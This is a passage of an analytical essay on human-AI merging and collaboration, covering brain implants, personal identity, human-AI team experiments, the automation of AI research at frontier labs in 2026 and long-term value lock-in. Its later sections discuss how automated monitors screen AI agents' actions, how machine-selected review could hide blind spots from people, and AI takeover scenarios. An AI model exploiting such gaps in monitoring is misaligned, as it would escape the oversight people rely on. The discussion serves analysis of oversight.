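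The first woman could be mistaken, because by the end her brain might contribute nothing and she might have no way of noticing. This doesn't spoil the benefit if she wanted to spend her days absorbed in forty literatures, but it does if she wanted to do the translating herself.

The feeling of growth also depends on the pace of change, and Goertzel's forecast is fast enough to make that a problem. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, but Goertzel expects the gap to be significantly shorter than 16 years. He thinks people may be able to make the change gradual in form even if it happens quickly. He would like humans to become more intelligent alongside machines and to combine with them, so that advanced AI is closely connected with people. But he admits that this route "also provides no guarantees".

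### Rita Leggett's implant

Some of the best evidence about what merging is like comes from patients. In *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, the journalist Christine Kenneally (2021) describes Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy who joined the first human trial of an implant that predicted seizures. In November 2010, when Leggett was 49, a surgeon laid a strip of sixteen electrodes across the surface of her brain and ran wires to a transmitter in her chest. Researchers used recordings of her seizures to fit an algorithm to her brain. When it predicted a seizure, a handheld unit showed a red light, which gave her about fifteen minutes to take medication or get to bed. She had been having about three seizures a month, according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, and had none during the two-year trial.

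The device only gave her a warning. It did none of her thinking and sent nothing into her brain. But she had never been able to trust herself before, and she told Kenneally that she and the device "became one".

NeuroVista, the Seattle company that made it, then ran out of money after spending $70 million. The battery was designed to last three years, and the company could no longer help if a wire broke or the site became infected. Leggett tried to buy the implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage for it. She was the last participant to have hers removed. Her seizures returned, and when Kenneally visited six years later, Leggett wept and said she missed her device.

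The Miami Herald says Leggett was forced to have the implant removed. Kenneally calls the removal inevitable and reports that everyone involved was sympathetic and let Leggett keep the implant as long as possible. Both can be right, since a patient may object to an operation and still have no safe alternative.

The case report on Leggett, *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), draws on interviews over six years and describes lasting trauma after her implant was removed. Marcello Ienca, a coauthor, told MIT Technology Review that if an implant can become part of a person's self, nobody should remove it without that person's consent unless there is a medical need. He compared removing it without consent to taking an organ.

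*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* reaches a similar conclusion from the extended mind thesis, the controversial claim that objects outside the brain can be part of someone's mind. Erler and Müller list the usual conditions. The object must be reliably available and regularly used, its information must be easy to access, and the person must accept that information more or less automatically. Leggett's warning light seems to have met all these conditions. If it was part of her mind, her right to mental integrity might have covered it, but a right to keep the implant wouldn't have provided a replacement battery.

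Other patients reacted differently. Hannah Galvin, a young woman who had been devoted to dance before she developed epilepsy, joined the same trial and came to hate her device. It correctly warned her of up to a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known about, and she felt as if someone else were inside her head. She was very relieved when it came out. The system worked remarkably well for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial. *Narrative Devices* cites a study of six participants in a trial of this kind, only two of whom described a change in their sense of self.

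Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, reviewed 100 publications on removing neural implants and found that only seven discussed identity. They warn that most studies of psychological harm did not thoroughly assess patients before implantation, so it is hard to say what caused the harm or how common it is. The physical danger can be clearer, as when removing a brain stimulator brought on nearly fatal crises in a few Parkinson's patients.

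An implant can change the lives of people who don't have one. Kenneally describes a French study from 2006 in which 65 per cent of patients had a marriage or relationship break down within two years of an otherwise successful implant. In another case, a woman with an implant became so impulsive that her family said they grieved for the person she had been.

### Depending on a supplier

Leggett's device was simple enough that she could check it herself, because a seizure either came or didn't. Users of more ambitious devices may have no such test. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) point out that users can't easily see how an AI system interprets their brain signals, or notice if it nudges them towards choices that benefit someone else. They propose that these systems should owe users the same duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that doctors and lawyers owe their clients.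 They would build these duties into the software as well as the law, with a "guardian" model as part of the design.

This might restrain a company that wanted to exploit its users, but NeuroVista failed its patients by going out of business. To protect patients from that, someone would have to set money aside before the first operation, or give another firm the right and knowledge to maintain the devices.

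An upload would depend on her supplier even more than Leggett did, because Leggett could go on living without her implant, while an upload would stop thinking when the supplier's computers stopped. If she fell behind on her payments, the company could slow her down or switch her off. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) asks who would own the computers that digital minds ran on.

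### Who could merge, and who could refuse

Torres thinks the technology industry's billionaires would reserve merging with AI for themselves, citing their gated communities, their bunkers and their interest in leaving for Mars. This is better evidence of how they like to live than of what they would sell, since a company can earn more from a billion customers than from a thousand. Still, the rich might get even a cheap device several years before everyone else, which would matter a lot if AI were changing the world during those years. Erler and Müller add that equal access wouldn't ensure equal benefits, because some people's brain activity may be harder for a device to use.

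Other people will not want it at all. Torres quotes Kurzweil's warning that anyone who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Refusing could put people at a disadvantage even if every government protected the right to refuse. If most surgeons at a hospital had implants and made fewer mistakes, patients would have good reason to avoid a surgeon without implants.

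Coercion could be more direct in the armed forces, where soldiers have to obey orders. Erler and Müller think pressure to have brain surgery is less likely in civilian life for the foreseeable future. But employers might require headsets that monitor attention, which some Chinese schools have already tried. Erler and Müller find such a requirement less obviously wrong than a compulsory implant and compare it to compulsory staff training, but they ask whether people have a right to let their minds wander at work.

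By Hanson's reasoning, an implant would protect a surgeon's job only until machines could do it without her. She might have accepted irreversible surgery for ten more years of work.

*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* proposes stopping non-medical implants until researchers understand their effects on the mind, citing the rights to privacy, health and mental integrity. A moratorium would spare the surgeon from having to choose between an implant and her job, but it would also stop a colleague who wanted one. In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider says the decision should be both cultural and individual, and that AI companies shouldn't make it. The cultural and individual decisions can conflict, since someone who refuses to merge may find it very hard to live in a culture that has decided to do so.

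### Replacing a brain one per cent at a time

A person can benefit from merging with AI only if she still exists afterwards. Suppose a surgeon replaces 1 per cent of a woman's brain every month with chips that do exactly what the removed neurons did. After each operation she goes home, recognises her children and remembers the month before. After 100 months, she has no neurons left.

Schneider thinks the woman may be dead. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, in Scientific American, Schneider argues that if the self depends on a working brain, a person who replaces too much of it with microchips will at some point kill herself. Schneider calls this "brain drain". On this account, the woman's children now live with something that only behaves like their mother.

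But it is hard to say when she died, because the fiftieth operation removed no more than the forty-ninth. There might be an exact point that nobody can detect, or dying this way might be a matter of degree, like going bald. The woman can't settle the question by checking how she feels, because whoever is there in month 100 will say she feels fine.

Kurzweil and many other transhumanists accept patternism, the view that a person is a pattern, like a program, and survives as long as the pattern does. On this view, the woman survives all 100 operations because the chips preserve her pattern. Schneider objects that a pattern can have more than one copy. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Artificial You*, a review of her book, describes her example of a dying person who has his body duplicated and his brain uploaded in full detail. Schneider says the duplicate is someone else. Similarly, the surgeon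 could use the woman's records to build a second set of chips. Two women would then have her pattern, but they couldn't both be her, because they would be two different people.

A patternist can reply that the pattern must also follow a continuous path through space and time. The monthly operations would meet this requirement, but an upload sent to a distant server would not. But according to the review, the requirement doesn't give a principled line between uploading, which the person wouldn't survive, and minor enhancements, which she presumably would. It is unclear, for example, whether replacing 10 per cent a month is safe if 1 per cent is, or whether she would survive if the surgeon replaced everything in one afternoon, a sliver at a time.

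The chips in this example only copy the neurons they replace. The chips Musk hopes for would add abilities, so they would change the pattern too. If the woman ended up with a perfect memory and could speak forty languages, but no longer cared about her old friends, even a patternist might doubt that she had survived.

### Parfit's reply

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is whether someone in the future has memories, intentions and a character connected to our own, rather than whether we survive. These connections come in degrees. Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. He would survive if only one transplant worked. But if both did, strictly speaking he wouldn't, because the two people couldn't both be him and there would be no reason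 to pick one of them. Parfit thought this double success could hardly be as bad as death.

If Parfit is right, the woman with the copied brain has lost little or nothing that matters, whether or not she is strictly the same person. But his view doesn't support unlimited merging. If the machine part of her mind kept doubling, she might eventually have less in common with the woman who first saw the surgeon than an adult has with herself as a baby. Not much of her would be left, even though there might be no particular month in which she died.

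If Schneider is right, small implants may be safe, but thorough merging could kill the people it was meant to save. Those people might do better on the autonomous route, provided the machines left them alone. On Parfit's view, the collaborative route benefits those who merge, though that benefit shrinks as the upgrades continue.

In Nautilus' *You Won't Survive a Merger with AI*, Schneider also considers people who think there is no self to preserve. She notes that they might still want to enhance themselves, because they value higher forms of consciousness and would like their "successor" to have one. But an AI that engineers built from scratch could also be such a successor if it were conscious, so the collaborative route has little special appeal for them.

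### Personal, humanity-wide and cosmic goals

Some disagreements about the route would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Goertzel traces many disputes about AI to three kinds of goal. Personal goals concern oneself, family and friends. Humanity-wide goals concern the present and future human race. Cosmist goals, as he calls them, concern spreading values such as life, joy, growth and discovery through the universe, whoever or whatever carries them.

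Suppose the autonomous route would produce a cure for ageing in 20 years but leave most people with nothing important to do. The collaborative route would take 40 years to produce the cure but give most people a part in what followed. Suppose everyone also agrees that after 200 years the same kind of machines will be running everything.

A woman of 65 with personal goals has good reason to prefer the autonomous route, because she is much more likely to live to 85 than to 105. Her 20-year-old granddaughter has time to wait and might prefer the collaborative route for equally personal reasons. Someone with humanity-wide goals has to weigh the deaths of the grandmother's generation against the lives of the generations after it. A Cosmist may hardly care which route people choose, since a 20-year delay is tiny on a cosmic scale. They would mostly want to know which route was less likely to end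 in disaster.

Goertzel thinks the conflict between humanity-wide and Cosmist goals largely disappears once people consider what they can achieve. Nobody controls the whole world, and both groups should want civilisation to get through the coming decades without a catastrophe. That seems right, but it doesn't help the grandmother. For personal goals, Goertzel himself recommends advancing longevity, uploading and brain enhancement as rapidly as possible, and she might die if development proceeds with the caution that suits everyone else.

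### Existing people and all future lives

How much the consequences for humans matter also depends on whose lives count. Some philosophers give priority to people who already exist. Jan Narveson summed up this attitude in 1973 by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Others count every life equally, whenever it is lived, so for them a good life in the year 12000 matters as much as one today.

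Suppose the collaborative route would give each of the eight billion people now alive ten extra years of good life, or 80 billion years in total, and that the future could contain 10¹⁸ years of life. If the choice of route has no effect on the far future, the routes differ by 80 billion years on either view. Someone who counts all lives equally should still care about that difference. But it is less than a ten-millionth of what the future could contain, so work that made the far future even slightly more likely to go well could easily matter more.

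The two views lead to different conclusions if there is any real doubt about the second premise. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the collaborative route would save all those future years, which would otherwise be lost. The expected gain is a trillion years, more than twelve times the benefit to people now alive. If all lives count equally, the benefit to people now alive is then a small part of what is at stake. But if each future year has a thousandth of the weight of a year for someone now alive, the trillion counts as only a billion, and the benefit to people now alive is 80 times as important as everything else.

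A one-in-a-million chance of changing the future isn't enough by itself, though, because the collaborative route might be just as likely to make the far future worse as better, for instance by giving lasting power to the "sinister elite" that Vinge feared. The two chances would then cancel out, and the comparison would again depend on the 80 billion years. To get the trillion, we need a reason to think that keeping people involved would make the far future better.

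Giving strict priority to existing people could also mean ignoring many of those who live through the transition. If the transition took a century, most of the people in its later stages wouldn't have been born when the choice was made, yet they might be the ones who had the implants, lost their jobs or depended on a company to be able to think. Protecting everyone who lives through the change therefore requires caring about at least some people who don't exist yet.

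## Whether people still add anything as machines improve

The argument that the route matters mainly for people assumes that machines will eventually do nearly all the thinking. If that is right, the human contribution should already be fading wherever machines have become very good. People can supply skill by doing part of the work better than the machine could, check the machine's work and correct its mistakes, or decide what is wanted by choosing the aim of the work. A radiologist uses skill when she reads a scan, and checks when she reviews a program's reading of it. Her patient decides what is wanted when he turns down an operation that might give him two more years, because he would spend most of them in hospital. A machine could take over any one of these roles and leave the others to people.

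### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess has the longest record of people and strong machines working together. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match that let both players consult computers during play, much as Vinge had proposed. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month before. Because the computers caught both players' tactical mistakes, Kasparov's greater skill at calculation no longer gave him an advantage.

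In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with powerful computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary ones. They didn't understand chess as well as the grandmasters, but Kasparov credited the way they managed their computers, making the machines look very deeply into the positions that mattered. Strong players with laptops also did better than Hydra, a specialised chess computer playing alone. So people still added something eight years after a machine had beaten the best human player, though their contribution was no longer mainly ordinary chess skill.

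Chess programs have improved so much since then that one running on a phone can beat any human player, and a grandmaster who overrules a top program is far more likely to spoil its move than to improve it. People are most likely to still help in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move. Its international federation allows computers, and nearly all the games in its top events now end in draws. People may be adding nothing, or each player may be adding something that the other's program is strong enough to withstand. Any such advantage can't be very large, because it almost never wins a game. Testing whether it exists would require matching people with programs against programs alone, with equal hardware and equal time.

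We can't learn from chess whether people would keep choosing the goals, because the rules of chess fix the goal. Those rules also made chess unusually easy for computers, so people may stay useful for longer in less clearly defined work.

### Experiments with human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from studies of many other tasks, such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. From 5,126 papers, it selected 74 that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. The 74 papers were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 results.

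The table gives the averages as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What they compared | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

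Human-AI teams usually beat people working alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. MIT Sloan quotes one of the researchers as saying that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

For the long run, the last two rows matter more than the overall average. Teams gained where the people were better and lost where the AI was better. If machines overtake people at one task after another, people will go from improving the result to making it worse. This is an inference, because the experiments compared different tasks rather than following one task as AI improved. They also used AI from before mid-2023, which was much weaker than today's, so machines have probably already overtaken people at some of these tasks.

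One group of researchers used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. With the AI's help they reached 69 per cent, which was still worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and with the AI they reached 90 per cent, more than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

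Teams did better at creating things, such as texts or images, than at choosing between given options. The average was +0.19 for creating and −0.27 for choosing. The positive average comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues think that in creative work the person often supplies the idea and the AI fills in the routine parts. Licklider hoped for a similar division of labour, which makes sense as long as people have the better ideas.

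Few experimenters tried to divide the work sensibly. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned each partner its own part of the job in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to exclude tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, where a partnership might help most. Better-designed teams could therefore beat these results, but only if the person did some part of the job better than the AI.

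### When a check does more harm than good

Checking may seem likely to outlast skill, because a person doesn't have to be better than the machine overall to catch some of its mistakes. But she will also sometimes overrule it when it is right. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its mistakes that she corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that she changes to wrong ones. Her check lowers the error rate by

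ce − f(1 − e),

which is positive only if e is greater than f / (c + f). Suppose she corrects half of the machine's mistakes and spoils 1 per cent of its correct answers. Her check then helps only while the machine is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time.

| Machine's mistakes in 1,000 cases | Mistakes she corrects | Correct answers she spoils | Effect of her check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9 | 41 fewer mistakes |
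| 20 | 10 | about 10 | almost none |
| 10 | 5 | about 10 | about 5 more mistakes |

She is equally good at her job in all three rows, but as the machine improves there are fewer mistakes for her to find. She can stay useful for longer by overruling the machine less often. Her check may also be worth having if the mistakes she catches are much worse than the ones she causes, just as an airline would accept many needless delays to prevent one crash.

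People can be bad at judging when to overrule a machine. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, describe an experiment in which MIT researchers gave radiologists predictions from CheXpert, a diagnostic program that did better than two-thirds of them. The doctors often overrode confident predictions, and often deferred to uncertain ones when their own judgement was better. Autor and Manyika write that the doctors' accuracy fell, though the researchers they quote claim only that it did not rise on average.

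These doctors should have had something to add, since they could use patients' histories and conversations that CheXpert couldn't process. But the program gave them little idea of how it had reached its prediction. When a doctor disagreed with it, she could only pick its answer or her own, whereas she and a human colleague could talk until one of them noticed what the other had missed.

People can also lose the skills they need to check a machine's work. In June 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze over between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. The autopilot switched itself off, as designed, and a startled crew with little recent practice in flying by hand faced at least nineteen warning messages. Autor and Manyika, drawing on the historian David Mindell, explain that the aircraft was still perfectly flyable. The pilots could have recovered by lowering the nose and keeping the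 wings level, but they stalled the plane and it crashed. A better autopilot gives pilots even less practice, and the cases it still hands over are likely to be more unusual. Tong also lists gradual deskilling as a cause of poor results in human-AI teams.

Designers can avoid some of this by keeping the person involved in the task. A head-up display shows flight data on a clear screen in the pilot's line of sight while she lands the plane herself. According to Autor and Manyika, airlines have found that tail strikes and burst tyres are less common with these displays than with automatic landing. Pilots therefore improve the result, though they may stop doing so once automatic landing gets better.

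Most experiments have also given people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which of their answers were right. Only ten of the studies gave such feedback.

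Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better partner alone (−0.31). With both, the average was +0.3, though this comes from only 24 results and the true value could be zero. None of the studies compared people who got feedback with otherwise similar people who didn't, so something else may explain the difference.

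In three studies with trial-by-trial records, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful signals to learn from. This can stop the team from doing worse than the AI alone, but a person who always follows the AI adds nothing to it. For many decisions that could shape the long run, such as whether to adopt a treaty or a constitution, feedback comes far too late for people to learn this way.

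### AI research in 2026

If people contribute less as machines improve, the consequences would be largest in AI research, because Good's intelligence explosion begins when machines become better than people at designing machines. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how close AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had come to doing this work. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to the web and specialised processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for the conference.

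The researchers gave one of the AI agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven people surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. They were weak at judging what to do next. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, unconvincing tests, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When other AI programs criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

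Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they might have preferred the approach they had taken to the same questions. Six days is short for questions on which the authors had spent months, but the agents chose not to use everything they had. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

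They also admit they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. Much of that progress may come from improving a number that a computer can calculate, such as how fast a model trains, and agents have already beaten human experts at several such tasks. Machines can take over a skill quickly once it can be scored automatically. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which an AI has to reproduce a published study from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were close to the maximum.

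The companies have also published figures on their own researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, reports that a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. The person may have rescued a stuck agent, which takes skill, or changed their mind about what they wanted. OpenAI used an AI program to classify the tasks, left out those with an uncertain outcome, and calls its measurements preliminary.

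According to the same post, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers before June. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 days for every day of human labour, so people accounted for about a quarter of the hours. But an agent's hour may be worth much less than a researcher's, and OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these figures.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index meant to measure the human part of its research, based on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. At level 3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26 per cent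 of its AI research and development at level 4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. If a model overrates the work of similar models, the 26 per cent figure is too high. The index also measures people's share of the work, not their influence, so a project could count as AI-led even if its supervisor had caught a flaw that would have ruined it.

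Outsiders have had only limited success in checking these figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

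Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, doubt that tests of ability alone can show how far companies have automated real research. They propose also tracking other measures, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital. That would come close to measuring Restrepo's shrinking labour share inside AI companies.

### Who checks the agents

As agents write more of the code, people spend more of their time checking it. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in this position has a strong reason to hand the checking to agents too.

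Anthropic has largely automated the monitoring of its agents' behaviour. The company said about 30,000 agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. An automatic monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. According to Mint, another system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

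People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged records. If each took an hour to read, one or two employees could read the 50, but reading all 100,000 would take 2,500 full-time employees. People can check records on this scale only because machines select which ones they see, so a problem that the machines consistently miss may never reach a person.

Kirgis and colleagues' experiment suggests that people who check AI work add a sense of which faults matter most. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders. For example, one author complained that an agent had tried a few signals that failed and then concluded that no useful signal existed, and the agent's own reviewer had made nearly the same objection. But the AI reviews listed such serious faults next to trivial ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, while the human graders knew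 which were fatal. It's also unclear how good the agents' own reviewer was, because it never accepted a draft and might have rejected a good paper as well.

### Machines that nobody can grade

All of these tests needed someone who could recognise good work. In the studies Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the experimenters could score people's answers, and the NeurIPS authors had spent months on the questions they graded. Nobody could test a superintelligence's research this way if a human expert needed a lifetime to follow it. So no current result measures what people would add in a world with superintelligence.

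Chess is the closest thing to a test of this, because machines play far better than any person and games have clear results. The human contribution to play has almost disappeared. But a chess program is superhuman only at chess. In work without clear results, people could stop adding anything long before anyone noticed, or they could keep catching a rare kind of mistake that all the machines make.

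The second possibility is serious because if companies trained all their AI systems in similar ways, the systems might share a blind spot, and checking one with another wouldn't reveal it. A person might notice it because her mind works differently, but she would have to be extremely careful about when to intervene. If the machine were wrong once in a million cases and she caught half of its mistakes, she would do more harm than good unless she spoiled fewer than one in two million of its correct answers. She might manage this by intervening only when a disaster seemed likely, but she would have to recognise the disaster in time.

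### Deciding what is wanted

A machine doesn't take over the job of deciding what is wanted just by becoming more accurate. OpenAI states in its September post that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It also finds that very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. By itself, that would be weak evidence that people still set the direction, because a short plan can guide a lot of work.

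Some of what companies call human judgement is a skill that machines can learn, such as choosing the experiment most likely to make a model faster. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps that its models and its researchers would have taken in research sessions. The best model made the better choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. These figures are also the company's own, and they depend on who judged which choice was better. But if they are roughly right, people can't count on keeping this part of the work. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

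Whether to make the model faster at all is a different kind of question. Suppose a town must choose between a new hospital and a new library. An AI might forecast the effects of both far better than any councillor, and might even predict the townspeople's vote. But if it built the hospital without asking them, they would not have chosen it, even if the prediction was correct. People would keep a role in such decisions as long as somebody cared that people made them.

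None of the experiments or company figures shows people losing this role because they are bad at it, but they could lose it in other ways. People make the decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic because those companies chose to have them do so, and the companies could change that. People could also keep the role in name but stop making the decisions, like the legislator who signs whatever her AI advisers draft.

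## Whether human influence at the start would last

Even if people eventually approve whatever their AI advisers draft, some of their earlier decisions might last. Goertzel granted that the human part of a hybrid could shrink to a quadrillionth, but he thought that people, cyborgs or a global brain might still help to shape "the initial launch of superintelligence". If the launch determines what follows, the collaborative route could affect what happens long after humans are no longer part of the system.

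Suppose the hybrid civilisation's engineers write a rule into their first superintelligent systems that nobody may build a mind that can't refuse work. Nobody in the automated civilisation thinks of such a rule. A century later, humans no longer make decisions in either civilisation. If the rule is still in force in the year 12000, billions of machine minds live differently because people once took the hybrid route.

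This argument for the collaborative route has three premises.

1. Features that civilisation has when superintelligence arrives last for a very long time.
2. Integration changes some of those features.
3. The change is for the better.

The first two are enough to show that the route matters in the long run, but the third is needed to show that people should prefer the collaborative route.

### How an institution could keep its values

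Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case for the first premise in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, people could build institutions that pursue the same values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim only that this would be feasible, and say much less about how likely it is.

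Finnveden and colleagues start with the reasons why no state has lasted that long. Foreign armies invade, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years. Rulers die, new technologies favour new values, and soldiers or officials rebel. Death may matter less than expected, since they cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

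An institution run by AI would first need to remember its purpose. Writing preserves a rule but not the mind of its author, so nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was an upload or an AI that had discussed the rule at length with the people who wrote it. Copying errors are easy to control. If each stored bit has one chance in a thousand of going wrong, a majority vote among three independent copies is wrong about three times in a million, and among five copies about once in 100 million. If the copies were kept on different continents, some would survive any local disaster.

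Preventing the values themselves from drifting is harder, because an AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the original judge and starting fresh copies for difficult cases. Suppose that in the year 5000 engineers invent a mind that splits into a thousand parts for an afternoon and then merges again, and the institution has to decide whether the rule gives each part the right to refuse work. The institution could start several copies of the judge, give them the facts in different orders, and let them compare conclusions. If they couldn't agree, it could ban the new kind of mind. It could also regularly return its everyday AI workers to an earlier, tested state. If it feared change enough, it could even halt philosophy or technological progress.

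The last requirement is to survive attacks and disasters. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution has no military or economic rival. Loyal AI systems would do all its essential work, so a strike could not bring it down, and it would have the resources to watch anyone who might be dangerous. An asteroid or supervolcano threatens people mainly because dust can block the sunlight that crops need, but machines could run on nuclear power. The main threat the institution might not survive is an attack by aliens.

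Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aliens aside. They are less sure about keeping AI systems loyal than about storing information or surviving disasters. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its makers intend, though a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods that a company racing its competitors couldn't. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

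If the stored judge were an upload, a human mind would still settle the hardest questions, even if it ran for only a few hours a century. But an AI built from scratch could also serve as the judge. The automated civilisation could therefore use all of these methods too, and preserve whatever values it started with.

### Lasting influence without a constitution

MacAskill lists further ways early choices could last in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He is answering the objection that almost everything people do now will "wash out" over long enough periods. He looks for effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future is.

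Early human influence could last if the same people stayed in power. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded himself in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Influence could also last if people designed the next generation. Children now grow up with views their parents dislike, which may be how some moral progress happens, but parents or governments who could choose a new mind's preferences might prevent this. People might also alter themselves to preserve their own views. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to any evidence and then live for a million years.

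Early choices about who owns what could also last without any ruler. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first might keep it indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Most of the resources that civilisation will ever have could then be allocated soon after superintelligence, while some people still had a say.

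MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is a personal judgement, not a calculation. His argument from consistency is more persuasive. Many people think an AI takeover would make the far future worse, which implies that one event this century can determine how good the future is millions of years later. They need a reason to deny that other events, such as America or China coming to dominate the world, could do the same. MacAskill allows that futures run by humans might resemble one another more than they resemble a future run by AI.

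Someone who thinks the route to advanced AI matters mainly for the people who live through it, because early differences fade over time, should also think that an AI takeover would be terrible for its victims but make little difference to the year 12000. Some people would accept this, but many who worry about AI would not.

### Two survival calculations

How long early influence lasts depends on how the risk of losing it changes over time. Suppose the rule about refusing work has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each century. Its chance of surviving 10,000 years, which is 100 centuries, is

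0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

After a million years, the chance is less than one in 10⁴³. A constant risk, however small, eventually wears away any influence.

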